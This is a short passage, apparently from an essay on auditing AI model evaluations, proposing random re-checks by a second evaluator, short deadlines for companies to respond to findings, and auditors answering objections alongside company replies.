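That last weakness is why re-checks of the organisation itself are valuable. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the pollution again, so nobody needed to know what auditors had written in their drafts. Once an AI evaluator has reported, a fifth of its tests could be chosen at random for a second evaluator to repeat on the same version of the model. If the second evaluator kept finding faults that the first had not mentioned, the first would have to explain the omissions, whether it had dropped the faults after a reply or never written them down.

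The deadline for responding to a finding should be short compared with the finding's useful life. A month may suit a report on a government department whose procedures change once a decade. Five working days for factual corrections and another five for a formal response would be more sensible for a model that the developer will replace within months. A company with a serious argument could keep making it after publication.

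The auditor should answer the company's objections in the same document, and the company should say who supplied the facts in its reply. An executive can sign for the organisation and attach a statement from the engineer who ran the tests. Readers should also know if the engineer agrees with the auditor and the executive does not, but few companies will volunteer this, so the auditor will usually have to interview the engineer privately to find out.
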